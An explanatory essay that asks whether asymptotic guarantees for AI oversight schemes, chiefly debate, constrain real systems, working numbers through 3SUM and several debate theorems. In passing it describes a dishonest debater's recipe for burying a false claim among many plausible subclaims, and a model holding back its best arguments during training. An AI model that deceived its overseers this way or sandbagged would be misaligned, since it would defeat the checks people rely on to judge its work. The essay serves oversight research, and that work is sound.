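# Asymptotic guarantees for AI oversight schemes, and whether they hold at realistic scale

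## What does an asymptotic guarantee promise about a real system?

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Developers train current models partly on human feedback. People mark a model's good outputs, and training makes similar outputs more common. This works only if people can tell which outputs are good. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that works alone in a sealed data centre for twelve hours and sends back a research paper worth one or two weeks of human labour. Whoever decides whether to reward the agent for that paper may not have two weeks to check it.

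Debate is a proposed oversight scheme in which two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. Its proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws. To save the judge's time, the debaters usually narrow the dispute to one subclaim after another, until the judge has only a small question to settle.

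In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, each working on one part of the question. Developers then train the model to give the team's answer on its own. Copies of the improved model help the person in the next round.

Regret-minimising agents come from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In the versions relevant to oversight, the agent can ask a supervisor, called a mentor, for the right action. The theorems bound the total reward the agent loses compared with a reference policy, such as the mentor's own.

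Researchers have proved theorems about all of these schemes. Many of the theorems show that a stated property holds once some resource is large enough. The resource might be data, training time, computing power or the quality of human judgements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls theorems of this kind asymptotic guarantees.

AISI wants such proofs because it doubts that the alternatives will be enough. Tests on current models may be weak evidence about later, more capable ones. Full formal verification, a proof that a particular system meets its specification, may be too hard. A theorem about the training process looks more attainable and could apply to models that nobody has built yet. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, argues that high assurance will take formal guarantees as well as experiments.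 Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, would likewise combine a guarantee with evidence from a model's behaviour and internals.

An asymptotic guarantee applies only when the amount of training is "large enough". If that is more training than anyone can pay for, the theorem is true but doesn't constrain the deployed model. Buhl and colleagues raise this worry about their own proposal, training by debate, which may turn out to have "bad constants or exponents".

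### The terms in the theorems

To prove results about oversight schemes, theorists model the human judge as a human oracle that takes a small question and returns an answer, and they usually assume the answer is correct. The number of calls to the oracle measures how much human work a scheme needs. But real judges get tired and share biases, and AISI lists systematic human error among the major open problems for debate.

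Theorems about debate usually describe an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. In an approximate equilibrium, a debater could still gain a little by doing so. A strategy here covers how a model would play every possible debate.

Regret is the total reward that an agent loses compared with a reference policy, such as a mentor's. If the mentor would have earned 1,000 points and the agent earns 940, the regret is 60. A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than time, for example in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ decisions. The average loss per decision then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With a constant of one, the average falls from 0.1 after 100 decisions to 0.01 after 10,000, while total regret grows from 10 to 100.

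Almost all of these guarantees use an error rate ε and a failure probability δ. The error rate is the fraction of cases in which the system is wrong. The failure probability is the chance that a statistical bound does not hold because the sample was unlucky. Suppose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and a hundred teams each collect their own sample and follow the same procedure. On average, at least 99 of them get a system that is wrong in at most 5% of cases. The remaining team may have a worse system and may not be able to tell from its own data.

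### What big-O notation leaves out

Computer scientists use big-O notation to describe how the resources an algorithm needs grow with the size of its input. An algorithm takes $O(n^2)$ steps on inputs of size $n$ if there are two fixed numbers, $c$ and $n_0$, such that it takes at most $c \cdot n^2$ steps whenever $n$ is at least $n_0$. The notation omits both numbers, so "$O(n^2)$" is equally true whether $c$, called the hidden constant, is 3 or $10^{30}$.

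Theorists omit the constant because they want results that don't depend on a particular computer, and the constant varies with the machine and with what counts as a step, while the exponent mostly does not. Many papers write $\tilde{O}$, which also drops powers of $\log n$. These are small compared with $n$, but for an input of a billion items the logarithm to base 2 is about 30, and its square is about 900.

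Big-O is also only an upper limit. An algorithm with a terrible bound may run quickly in practice, because the bound covers the worst input and the proof may overestimate the running time even for that input. A huge number in a theorem therefore means only that nobody has proved the running time to be small.

Some theorems give even less than a big-O bound with an unspecified constant. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that decides whether a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. It takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps for $n$ variables, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that no such algorithm exists. The little $o$ means that for any fixed fraction, say a thousandth, the exponent stays below that fraction of $n$ once $n$ is large enough, but the bound doesn't specify how large.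 An algorithm that needed the full $2^n$ steps for every $n$ up to a trillion, and improved only after that, would still satisfy it.

A finite-sample bound is the opposite kind of result. It has no unspecified constant, so anyone can put in an amount of data and get out a number. Suppose a fixed system answers $m$ randomly drawn test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is ε, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

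$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.01, the error rate is at most 0.46%. The corresponding limit statement is that the observed error rate approaches the true one as the number of questions grows. This is correct but gives no bound for 1,000 questions, so it is of little use to someone who has to make a decision with that many.

With only three test questions, the same formula gives an error rate of at most 154%. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what was already known, since no system can err in more than 100% of cases. Solving $(1-\varepsilon)^3 = 0.01$ directly, without the step to $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, gives a bound of about 78% for the same system and data, which is still high but nonvacuous. A vacuous bound can therefore come from a loose derivation, and then a better derivation may repair it.

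A guarantee binds for a system if it rules out some otherwise possible behaviour once we plug in that system's numbers. The same theorem can bind for one system and not another. For example, Buhl and colleagues rely on a regret bound for models that developers keep retraining during deployment. If the training objective is perfect, the model's total loss after $T$ decisions exceeds an aligned system's by $O(s \cdot k \cdot \sqrt{T})$, where $s$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and $k$ is the number of decisions between retrainings.

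But the total loss from $T$ decisions can never exceed $s \cdot T$ anyway. If the hidden constant is one, the bound drops below that ceiling only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$. For a developer who retrains after every 100 decisions, the bound rules nothing out until 10,000 decisions have passed. For one who retrains after every 10,000, it takes 100 million. Until then, a model could take the worst available action every time and stay within the bound.

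### A worked example: 3SUM

A recent result from outside AI oversight shows how far a theorem can be from a practical effect. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes $O(n^2)$ steps, and decades of work had improved on it only by logarithmic factors. Many researchers came to believe that the exponent 2 could not be lowered, and they used this 3SUM hypothesis as evidence that a family of other problems was hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves the hypothesis by presenting an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that runs in $O(n^{1.9992})$ steps.

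Now let $n$ be a billion, and pretend that the old and the new algorithm have the same hidden constant. The ratio of their costs is

$$\frac{n^{1.9992}}{n^2} = n^{-0.0008} = 10^{-0.0072} \approx 0.984.$$

The new algorithm saves 1.6% of the work. For it to save half, $n$ would have to be about $10^{376}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

Assuming equal constants is generous to the new algorithm. If its constant is just 2% larger, it saves nothing at a billion numbers. If its constant is a thousand times larger, the two algorithms take equally long at $n = 10^{3750}$. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that the hidden constants "are enormous" and that the algorithms are potentially impractical in their current form.

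The threshold $n_0$ can matter as much as the constant. The 3SUM algorithm relies on a fast way to compute selected entries of the product of an $N \times D$ matrix and a $D \times N$ matrix, where $N$ is much larger than $D$. In the version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote out for nonexperts, $D$ must be a power of four and $N$ must be at least $D^{18}$. The smallest permitted $D$ is 4, so that version of the theorem does not apply unless $N$ is at least $4^{18}$, or about 69 billion.

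The result is still a breakthrough, and the exponent of 1.9992 was soon improved. By 11 October 2026, within a week of the announcement, the record-tracking site Big O Speedrun listed an exponent of 1.962. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a much simpler algorithm with exponent 1.965, short enough to explain in about five pages. *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Zhou, 2026) cites an algorithm with an exponent of about 1.9203. For a billion numbers, and assuming equal constant factors, an algorithm with exponent 1.965 does about half the work of the textbook method, and one with exponent 1.9203 does about a fifth.

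So on paper, the bound went from negligible to substantial between early October and the end of November. But on a real machine, the fivefold saving disappears if the newer algorithm has one extra factor of $\log n$, which is 30 at this size. Chan and colleagues concede that their algorithm "may not be too practical either".

Integer multiplication is a more extreme example. The first algorithm to beat $O(n \log n)$, which OpenAI published in September 2026, lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 by about $1.6 \times 10^{-55}$. For numbers with a billion digits, again assuming equal constants, it would save far less than one step over the whole calculation. By 11 October, according to Big O Speedrun, the reduction in the exponent had reached about 0.0015, which would save around half a percent of the steps.

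Programmers call an algorithm "galactic" when it is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, judges that most, but not all, of the recent algorithms found by AI are galactic. Many older asymptotic improvements help at realistic sizes. Multiplying two million-digit numbers by the school method takes about $10^{12}$ digit operations, whereas methods built on the fast Fourier transform need on the order of $n \log n$, or 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. Even with a hidden constant of 1,000, the faster method would still be 50 times ahead. Both this and the first 3SUM result are improvements "in the limit", so telling them apart requires comparing operation counts at realistic input sizes.

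### Four checks

A theorem about oversight can fail to constrain a real model for reasons other than size, so putting in numbers is not enough. Four checks cover the differences between what the proof assumes and the real model.

**How large must the resource be?** The calculation is the same as for 3SUM, with human judgements, training steps or computing power in place of $n$. In prover-estimator debate, one player breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. AISI points out that the known proof's upper limit on the first player's computation includes a factor of $2^q$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 32 with five subclaims and more than a million with twenty. A real debater might need much less computation than the upper limit, but showing that would take experiments or a better proof.

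An asymptotic guarantee applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold there. The most obvious assumption is an oracle that always answers correctly, but others are less visible. For example, the theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that both players know which steps in an argument are fragile, meaning that a small error there would overturn the conclusion. AISI itself considers this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. More computing power does not help with a false assumption, so a guarantee that takes effect well within realistic scale can still fail to apply.

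The quantity a theorem bounds may not be the one that matters. Most of the theorems limit an average, such as the error rate or the regret per decision. A model with an error rate of 0.1% makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million answers, and the theorem does not restrict which answers those are. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to settings where a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. Correctness and honesty can also differ. When debate cannot settle a question correctly, a user would at least want the model's honest best guess, but the current theorems concern correct answers and, according to AISI, allow any output in such a case.

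A guarantee may be proved for something other than the deployed model. A proof about debaters in equilibrium applies to a trained model only if training reached the equilibrium. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes one way training could fall short. A model could hold back its best arguments during training so that they are never reinforced, and a practical amount of training might then fail to bring them out. In learning theory, some bounds are proved for a compressed or randomised version of a neural network, while the developer deploys the original.

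Even the modest bound from 1,000 test questions can fail some of these checks. The scale is realistic, since a thousand questions are easy to collect. But the derivation assumes that those questions are a random sample of what the system will be asked, which stops being true once users make new kinds of request. The 0.46% limit is an average, so it allows 4,600 mistakes in a million answers, however serious they are. It also applies only to the exact system that was tested, and doesn't cover a version that the developer fine-tunes afterwards.

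## How much human judgement do the debate theorems require?

Debate is supposed to save human time, so the judge's workload is a natural first quantity to estimate from its theorems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved the earliest of these theorems in *AI safety via debate* by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. The number of steps in such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

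Without help, such a judge can settle only the problems it can solve directly, which form the class P. If an AI can give it a proposed solution, it can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Adding a second AI to attack the solution extends the range further, as do more rounds of attack and defence. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

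### One path through the tree

The proof uses the known result that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be turned into a game of polynomial length between a proponent, who argues for yes, and an opponent, who argues for no. The proponent can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

Take a game of three moves, each a choice between left and right, in which the proponent moves first and last. The judge can look at any ending and tell who won. The results for the proponent are:

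| Proponent opens | Opponent replies | Proponent ends with left | Proponent ends with right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | loss | win |
| left | right | loss | loss |
| right | left | win | loss |
| right | right | loss | win |

If the proponent opens with left, the opponent replies with right and wins whatever happens next. If the proponent opens with right, it has a winning last move after either reply, so the answer is yes. If the bottom-right entry were a loss instead, the opponent could beat both openings, and the answer would be no. In both versions, the judge hears three moves and checks one of the eight endings. With 100 moves, the judge would still check only one of about $10^{30}$ endings.

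Counting works in a similar way. Suppose the proponent claims there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It must state how many lie in each half of the range, and if the two counts add up to 80,000, at least one is false. The opponent points to a false one, the proponent splits that half again, and after 20 rounds one number remains. The judge does 20 additions and tests that number for primality.

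This depends on the players choosing the right branch every time. In a general game of this kind, nobody knows how to do that without exponential computation, so Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power. They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The theorem also limits the judge's workload only loosely. The number of steps must be polynomial in the input length $n$, but the theorem doesn't specify which polynomial. Even a limit of $n^2$ would allow ten billion steps for a contract of 100,000 characters.

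### Checking a single step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, put limits on both the judge and the honest debater. They start from a procedure, such as checking a long contract clause by clause, that people could in principle carry out in $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement.

The proponent writes down the result of every step. The opponent names one step as wrong. The judge reads the earlier results that step depends on and checks it, consulting the human oracle at most once. If the final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, so an honest opponent always has one to name. If every step is right, no challenge succeeds.

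The honest debater has to run the procedure about once, which takes $O(T \log T)$ time for a procedure of $T$ steps. The judge needs $O(l \log T)$ time, where $l$ is the length of one question to the oracle. For a procedure of a million steps, $T \log_2 T$ is about 20 million, but the debate still needs only one human judgement. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

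That is one judgement per debate, so a million training debates would still need a million judgements. Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the judges' verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. Wherever the procedure calls for human judgement, the debaters predict what people would say instead of asking them, and the theorem assumes they can do this very accurately.

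*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses software to illustrate a drawback of doubly-efficient debate. A model that submits a large code change would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In a recursive debate, it would have to expand only the parts that its opponent challenged. Doubly-efficient debate avoids recursion because recursion lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw among subclaims that neither side can resolve. The protocol also covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem. Its guarantee doesn't apply if an AI reaches a correct answer by a route that has no human-checkable argument of polynomial length.

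### When people disagree

One judgement is enough only if everybody gives the same answer to the same question. More realistically, people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. At each step that needs a judgement, the proponent states the probability of a yes. The debaters then draw an answer with that probability, using a joint coin toss that neither can rig alone, and go on to the next step. The opponent can stop the debate at any point and challenge a stated probability. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares the share who answer yes with the stated probability.

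Small errors in many probabilities can add up, so the theorem uses a measure of sensitivity, $K$. If no single answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by at most $K$ points. $K$ is about 1 for an average over a population, but far larger for a test of whether the number of yes answers is odd, because changing a single answer flips the result. The judge needs $O(K^2)$ human answers, however long the procedure is.

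For $K = 1$ this is "a constant number", which sounds cheap. But the protocol printed in the paper has the judge collect

$$192 \cdot (150K)^2 \cdot \ln 100$$

answers, or about 20 million for $K = 1$ and 2 billion for $K = 10$. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the proponent claims that three quarters of people would find a certain study clearly flawed, and the opponent objects. With the printed constants and $K = 1$, the proponent wins if the share among 20 million raters is within a sixth of a percentage point of 75%.

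This number is only an upper bound from a proof, and it is clearly higher than necessary. Replacing the proof's tail bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million answers, a sixth as many. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked proof of the theorem's correctness, uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt.

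If the printed constants are taken at face value, though, the theorem guarantees no saving in human judgements for any procedure that needs fewer than 20 million of them. It also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. A majority vote over about 130 debates would raise that to 99%, but every debate that ends in a challenge would need a new set of raters.

The honest debater's workload is even larger. In the full proof, which is in the paper's 2023 preprint, the debater estimates each probability from $192 \cdot (150K)^2 \cdot \ln(100T)$ simulated answers. For $K = 1$ and a million steps, that is 80 million simulated answers per step and $8 \times 10^{13}$ for the whole debate. A model that could output the probabilities directly would not need to sample, but the proof would still require them to be accurate to within a twelfth of a percentage point.

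### Counting the bits a judge reads

The conference slides on doubly-efficient debate list "tight quantitative bounds" on human queries among the things that debate theory needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) supplies these bounds for deterministic problems. It defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. This measure doesn't count anything the debaters write that the judge doesn't read.

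Suppose that a known circuit computes the answer to a question. A circuit is a network of $s$ logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proponent writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent gives the number of a gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the proponent's final answer is false, there must be such a gate. Going through the circuit from the input end, the first false value appears at a gate whose own inputs are correct. The judge needs $\log_2 s$ bits to read the gate's number and three more to read its output and two inputs:

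$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

For a circuit with a trillion gates, $\log_2 10^{12}$ is about 39.9, so the judge reads about 43 bits. The proponent's list of gate values fills 125 gigabytes, and the judge reads three bits of it. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to the total the judge reads.

The same method extends to PSPACE. The debaters first play out the 2018 game. The proponent then writes out, gate by gate, the computation the polynomial-time judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the opponent points to one gate. If that computation takes a circuit of $n^3$ gates, the real judge reads $3\log_2 n + 3$ bits, or 63 for a question of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debates in which the judge reads $O(\log n)$ bits can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE, except that the algorithm may also use a hint of polynomial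 length that depends only on the length of the question.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so $\ell$ is at least $\log_2 n$, or about 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge pick positions at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by only three bits. The proved upper limit depends on the size of the circuit, as in the example with 63, although the paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for a million-bit input regardless of the problem's complexity.

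The limit on how much the judge must read has no hidden constant, so it applies at practical sizes. The judge does not need to follow a trillion-gate calculation.

The number of bits the judge reads doesn't show how hard the debaters have to work. With a known circuit of a trillion gates, each debater evaluates every gate once, which a desktop computer can do in minutes. In a game of 100 two-way moves where a circuit of a million gates decides who won, the judge reads only 23 bits, fewer than for the trillion-gate circuit, but the players face $10^{30}$ endings. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take 40,000 years. Some games have shortcuts, but the theorem doesn't rely on them because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

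The same gap appears when theorists limit something other than how much the judge reads. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, shows that a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can settle any problem in P, again with computationally unbounded players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that early work in this field assumed an AI that could already solve the problem, and argues that learning should be central instead.

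### What a bit leaves out

In the circuit example, 40 of the 43 bits are an address, and the judge only has to check whether one of the remaining three bits follows from the other two. This is trivial only because the judge already knows what the gate at that address is supposed to do. A person judging a disputed sentence from the middle of a long argument first has to work out what it means.

Doubly-efficient debate allows for some of this through $l$, the length of a question to the human oracle. In the caffeine review, one question might include the full text of a study. Deciding whether the study's method is sound would count as a single query, even though it could take an afternoon.

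Experiments with human debaters illustrate the difference. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. People argued for right and wrong answers to physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the early free-form debates, even very capable judges who spent about an hour could not reliably pick the right answer.

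The team then had debaters narrow the dispute round by round, limiting each argument to 250 characters. At eight bits per character, that is 2,000 bits, nearly fifty times the 43 bits in the circuit example, but it was still too little to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. When challenged, dishonest debaters claimed to have meant whatever suited them at that point. Judges were supposed to focus on the final round, but they sometimes needed the earlier rounds to understand its claims.

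To deal with the shifting meanings, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of its opponent that cannot communicate. A dishonest debater then has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge spends time only on the passages that a debater quotes. This idea is the basis for the later protocols, in which the proponent writes everything down and the opponent points to one step.

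Irving and colleagues also foresaw that a judge might not understand the statements being debated. In their example, two AIs debate a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". If the conclusion follows from the premises, a judge who knows neither term can still see that it does. In theory, judges who see only a few statements at a time can settle as many problems as judges who see the whole debate. But Irving and colleagues suspected that people would judge worse this way, and they did not know whether a debater could get a judge to accept a flawed step by using words the judge can't understand.

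## What does debate cost when the debaters have limited computing power?

The judge can read so little because the debaters do the rest of the work, and the 2018 theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power. Real debaters are models with limited computing power. An honest model may detect that its opponent's argument contains a false subclaim but be unable to locate it. It then can't steer the debate to the error, so the judge never sees it.

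In the debate about the number of primes below a million, the opponent could find the false half by doing the count itself. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a debate where this doesn't work. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Both debaters know that it is composite, because fast tests can show this without finding its factors.

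Exactly one of those two statements is false, since only one of the two primes lies below the square root. A debater that could always pick the false statement could keep halving the range and would find the factor after about 1,024 steps. But the example assumes that neither model can factor the number, so the honest debater can only guess, and its chance of guessing right at every step is about one in $10^{308}$.

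The honest debater can argue that the number is composite by giving the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply, as the honest debater did, that some step must be wrong but it can't tell which. A judge who checks one random step in either argument will almost certainly find no error.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that errors in a proof are much easier to find than factors. But their experiments with human debaters worried them. For every physics question they were studying, they could construct a false argument with a hidden error that they saw no way to distinguish from an honest argument. Two of the honest arguments already contained around 30 statements each when less than half of the argument was written out, and a judge would often have needed to be at least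 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater.

They also give a general recipe for hiding an error. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then defends each of the two in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which one is false, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true.

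This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would expose an error. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with short proofs that a checker can verify using coin tosses.

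Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the proponent write out every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own version is short. So recursion is still attractive if it can be made safe.

### A debate about probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims and the estimator assigns them probabilities. Nobody has to point to a flaw in the argument, but to win, the prover has to find a place where those probabilities are wrong.

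The details here follow the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026. The prover first answers the question. The estimator states a probability that the right answer is yes, a random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a tiny reward if the draw matches its answer. Then comes a series of $d$ rounds, each of which goes like this:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
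2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A trusted random draw turns each probability into a yes or no before the estimator moves on, so later probabilities can depend on earlier draws.
3. A rule that both sides accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, computes from the $q$ answers whether the current claim holds.
4. If this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
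5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last round, a human judges the remaining statement, and the prover gains or loses in the same way. A copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate provides the evidence for that statement, much as in Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination. The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's.

The dishonest claim that RSA-2048 is prime can also be split into eight ranges of possible factors instead of two. The estimator gives the first range a probability of 7/8 of containing no factor. If that draw comes out yes, it gives the second range 6/7, then 5/6, down to zero for the eighth. Once a draw comes out no, the remaining ranges get a probability of one. Every sequence of draws then contains exactly one no, so the result is always "not prime", which matches the estimator's initial answer. If the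 prover picks a range and bets that 7/8 is too low, it gains 1/8 in seven cases out of eight and loses 7/8 in the eighth. On average it gains nothing, unless it can tell which range contains the factor.

### Why the argument has to be stable

The estimator can also use the same probabilities against a true claim. Suppose an honest prover presents a proof with eight steps, all of which must be right. The estimator labels the claim false and spreads its doubt over the steps as before, so each probability is off by only 1/8. After five such rounds, the error left for the human to see is one in 32,768.

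Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stable arguments. A breakdown is ρ-stable if errors of at most $e$ in the subclaims' probabilities change the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho e$. The eight-step proof has ρ = 8. If the conclusion survived the failure of any one step but not of two, ρ would be 4.

To match this, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the reward for the initial draw is 1/4,096 of a point, the first round is worth up to 1/1,024, and the human's verdict is worth up to a full point. If the estimator's first probability is off by $e$, then to stay consistent with it, the estimator must be off by at least $e/4$ on some subclaim in the first round, at least $e/16$ in the next, and so on. The error shrinks by at most a factor of four each round, while the stakes grow by exactly that factor. So whenever the estimator returns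 to the truth, or the human's verdict corrects it, the estimator loses at least $e/1{,}024$ for a lie that gained it only $e/4{,}096$.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. It limited the errors in each subclaim's probability given the earlier answers, whereas the corrected definition limits the errors in each subclaim's overall probability. Chen, Li and Xun, who are among the current version's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

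The two definitions can give very different results because an estimator's errors can be correlated. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a claim, and a majority is enough to establish it. If the probability for each study is off by at most ten percentage points whatever the earlier answers were, the chance of losing the majority is below 0.2%. If only the overall probabilities have to be within ten points, correlated errors can make the studies fail in groups of 17, and the majority is lost in up to 39% of draws. An argument could therefore look very stable under the old definition but be only moderately stable under the new one.

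### The two theorems

Theorem 6.1 of the revised paper uses two conditions, provability and stability. Provability means some prover within the available computing power can correctly answer the original question and every subclaim in the breakdown. Stability means the breakdown is ρ-stable. Suppose each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of inputs.

The completeness half of the theorem guarantees that, on all but a fraction 2γ of inputs, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average over the random draws. This holds even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

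The soundness half covers every prover, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is a margin that one can choose. The estimator's size, meaning the number of elementary operations it performs, each of which may consult the prover, is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{q \cdot 2^{3q} \cdot n \cdot d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

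for an input of length $n$. This half needs neither provability nor stability. A prover with a fragile argument can't count on a reward even if the argument is correct, so the protocol turns down some true claims in order to be safe against false ones.

Theorem 6.2 uses these rewards to derive a lower bound on the prover's accuracy. It sets η to $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and assumes that each of the two conditions fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of inputs. It also assumes that training ends close enough to equilibrium that either side would gain less than $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ by changing its strategy. The prover's answers are then correct on more than a fraction $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of inputs. In the 5ε term, 2ε comes from inputs where a condition fails, ε from the estimator's imprecision and 2ε from the inexact equilibrium.

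The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it. The proof needs this order because it builds the estimator for one particular prover, using that prover's answers. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to other researchers, Irving added that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. A stronger prover could lead the debate to places where the estimator has no defence.

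### Putting numbers in

Take eight subclaims per step, five rounds, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01, which gives an accuracy of 95%. The full tree of subclaims has $8^5$ = 32,768 leaves, each a small question that a person could answer. The margin that appears three times in Theorem 6.2 is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}} = \frac{0.01}{4^6} = \frac{0.01}{4{,}096} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

Certifying a system that is wrong up to 5% of the time requires that provability and stability each fail on no more than about 2.4 inputs per million. The requirement is this strict because an honest prover gains only 1/4,096 of a point on an ordinary input, but could lose a whole point in the final round on an input where one of the conditions fails. One such input in 4,096 would be enough to cancel its gains. To confirm a failure rate of 2.4 per million by testing, with 99% confidence, a developer would need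 about 1.9 million test inputs without a single failure, and would have to know the right answer to every subclaim for each of them.

Training has to be just as precise. If the prover could still gain three millionths of a point by switching strategies, the theorem would no longer guarantee 95%.

The limit on the estimator's size comes to

$$\frac{8 \cdot 2^{24} \cdot 5^2}{(0.01/4{,}096)^2} \cdot n \approx 5.6 \times 10^{20} \cdot n,$$

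before hidden constants. One of those constants is visible in the proof, which splits η into $2d+1$ equal parts. This puts 121 where the formula has $d^2 = 25$, and raises the limit to about $2.7 \times 10^{21} \cdot n$.

At one question a minute, a person could answer all 32,768 leaf questions in the tree in about 550 hours. In a doubly-efficient debate, the proponent could instead write down all the answers and the judge would check one. For a tree of this size, the theorem does not guarantee any saving over either method.

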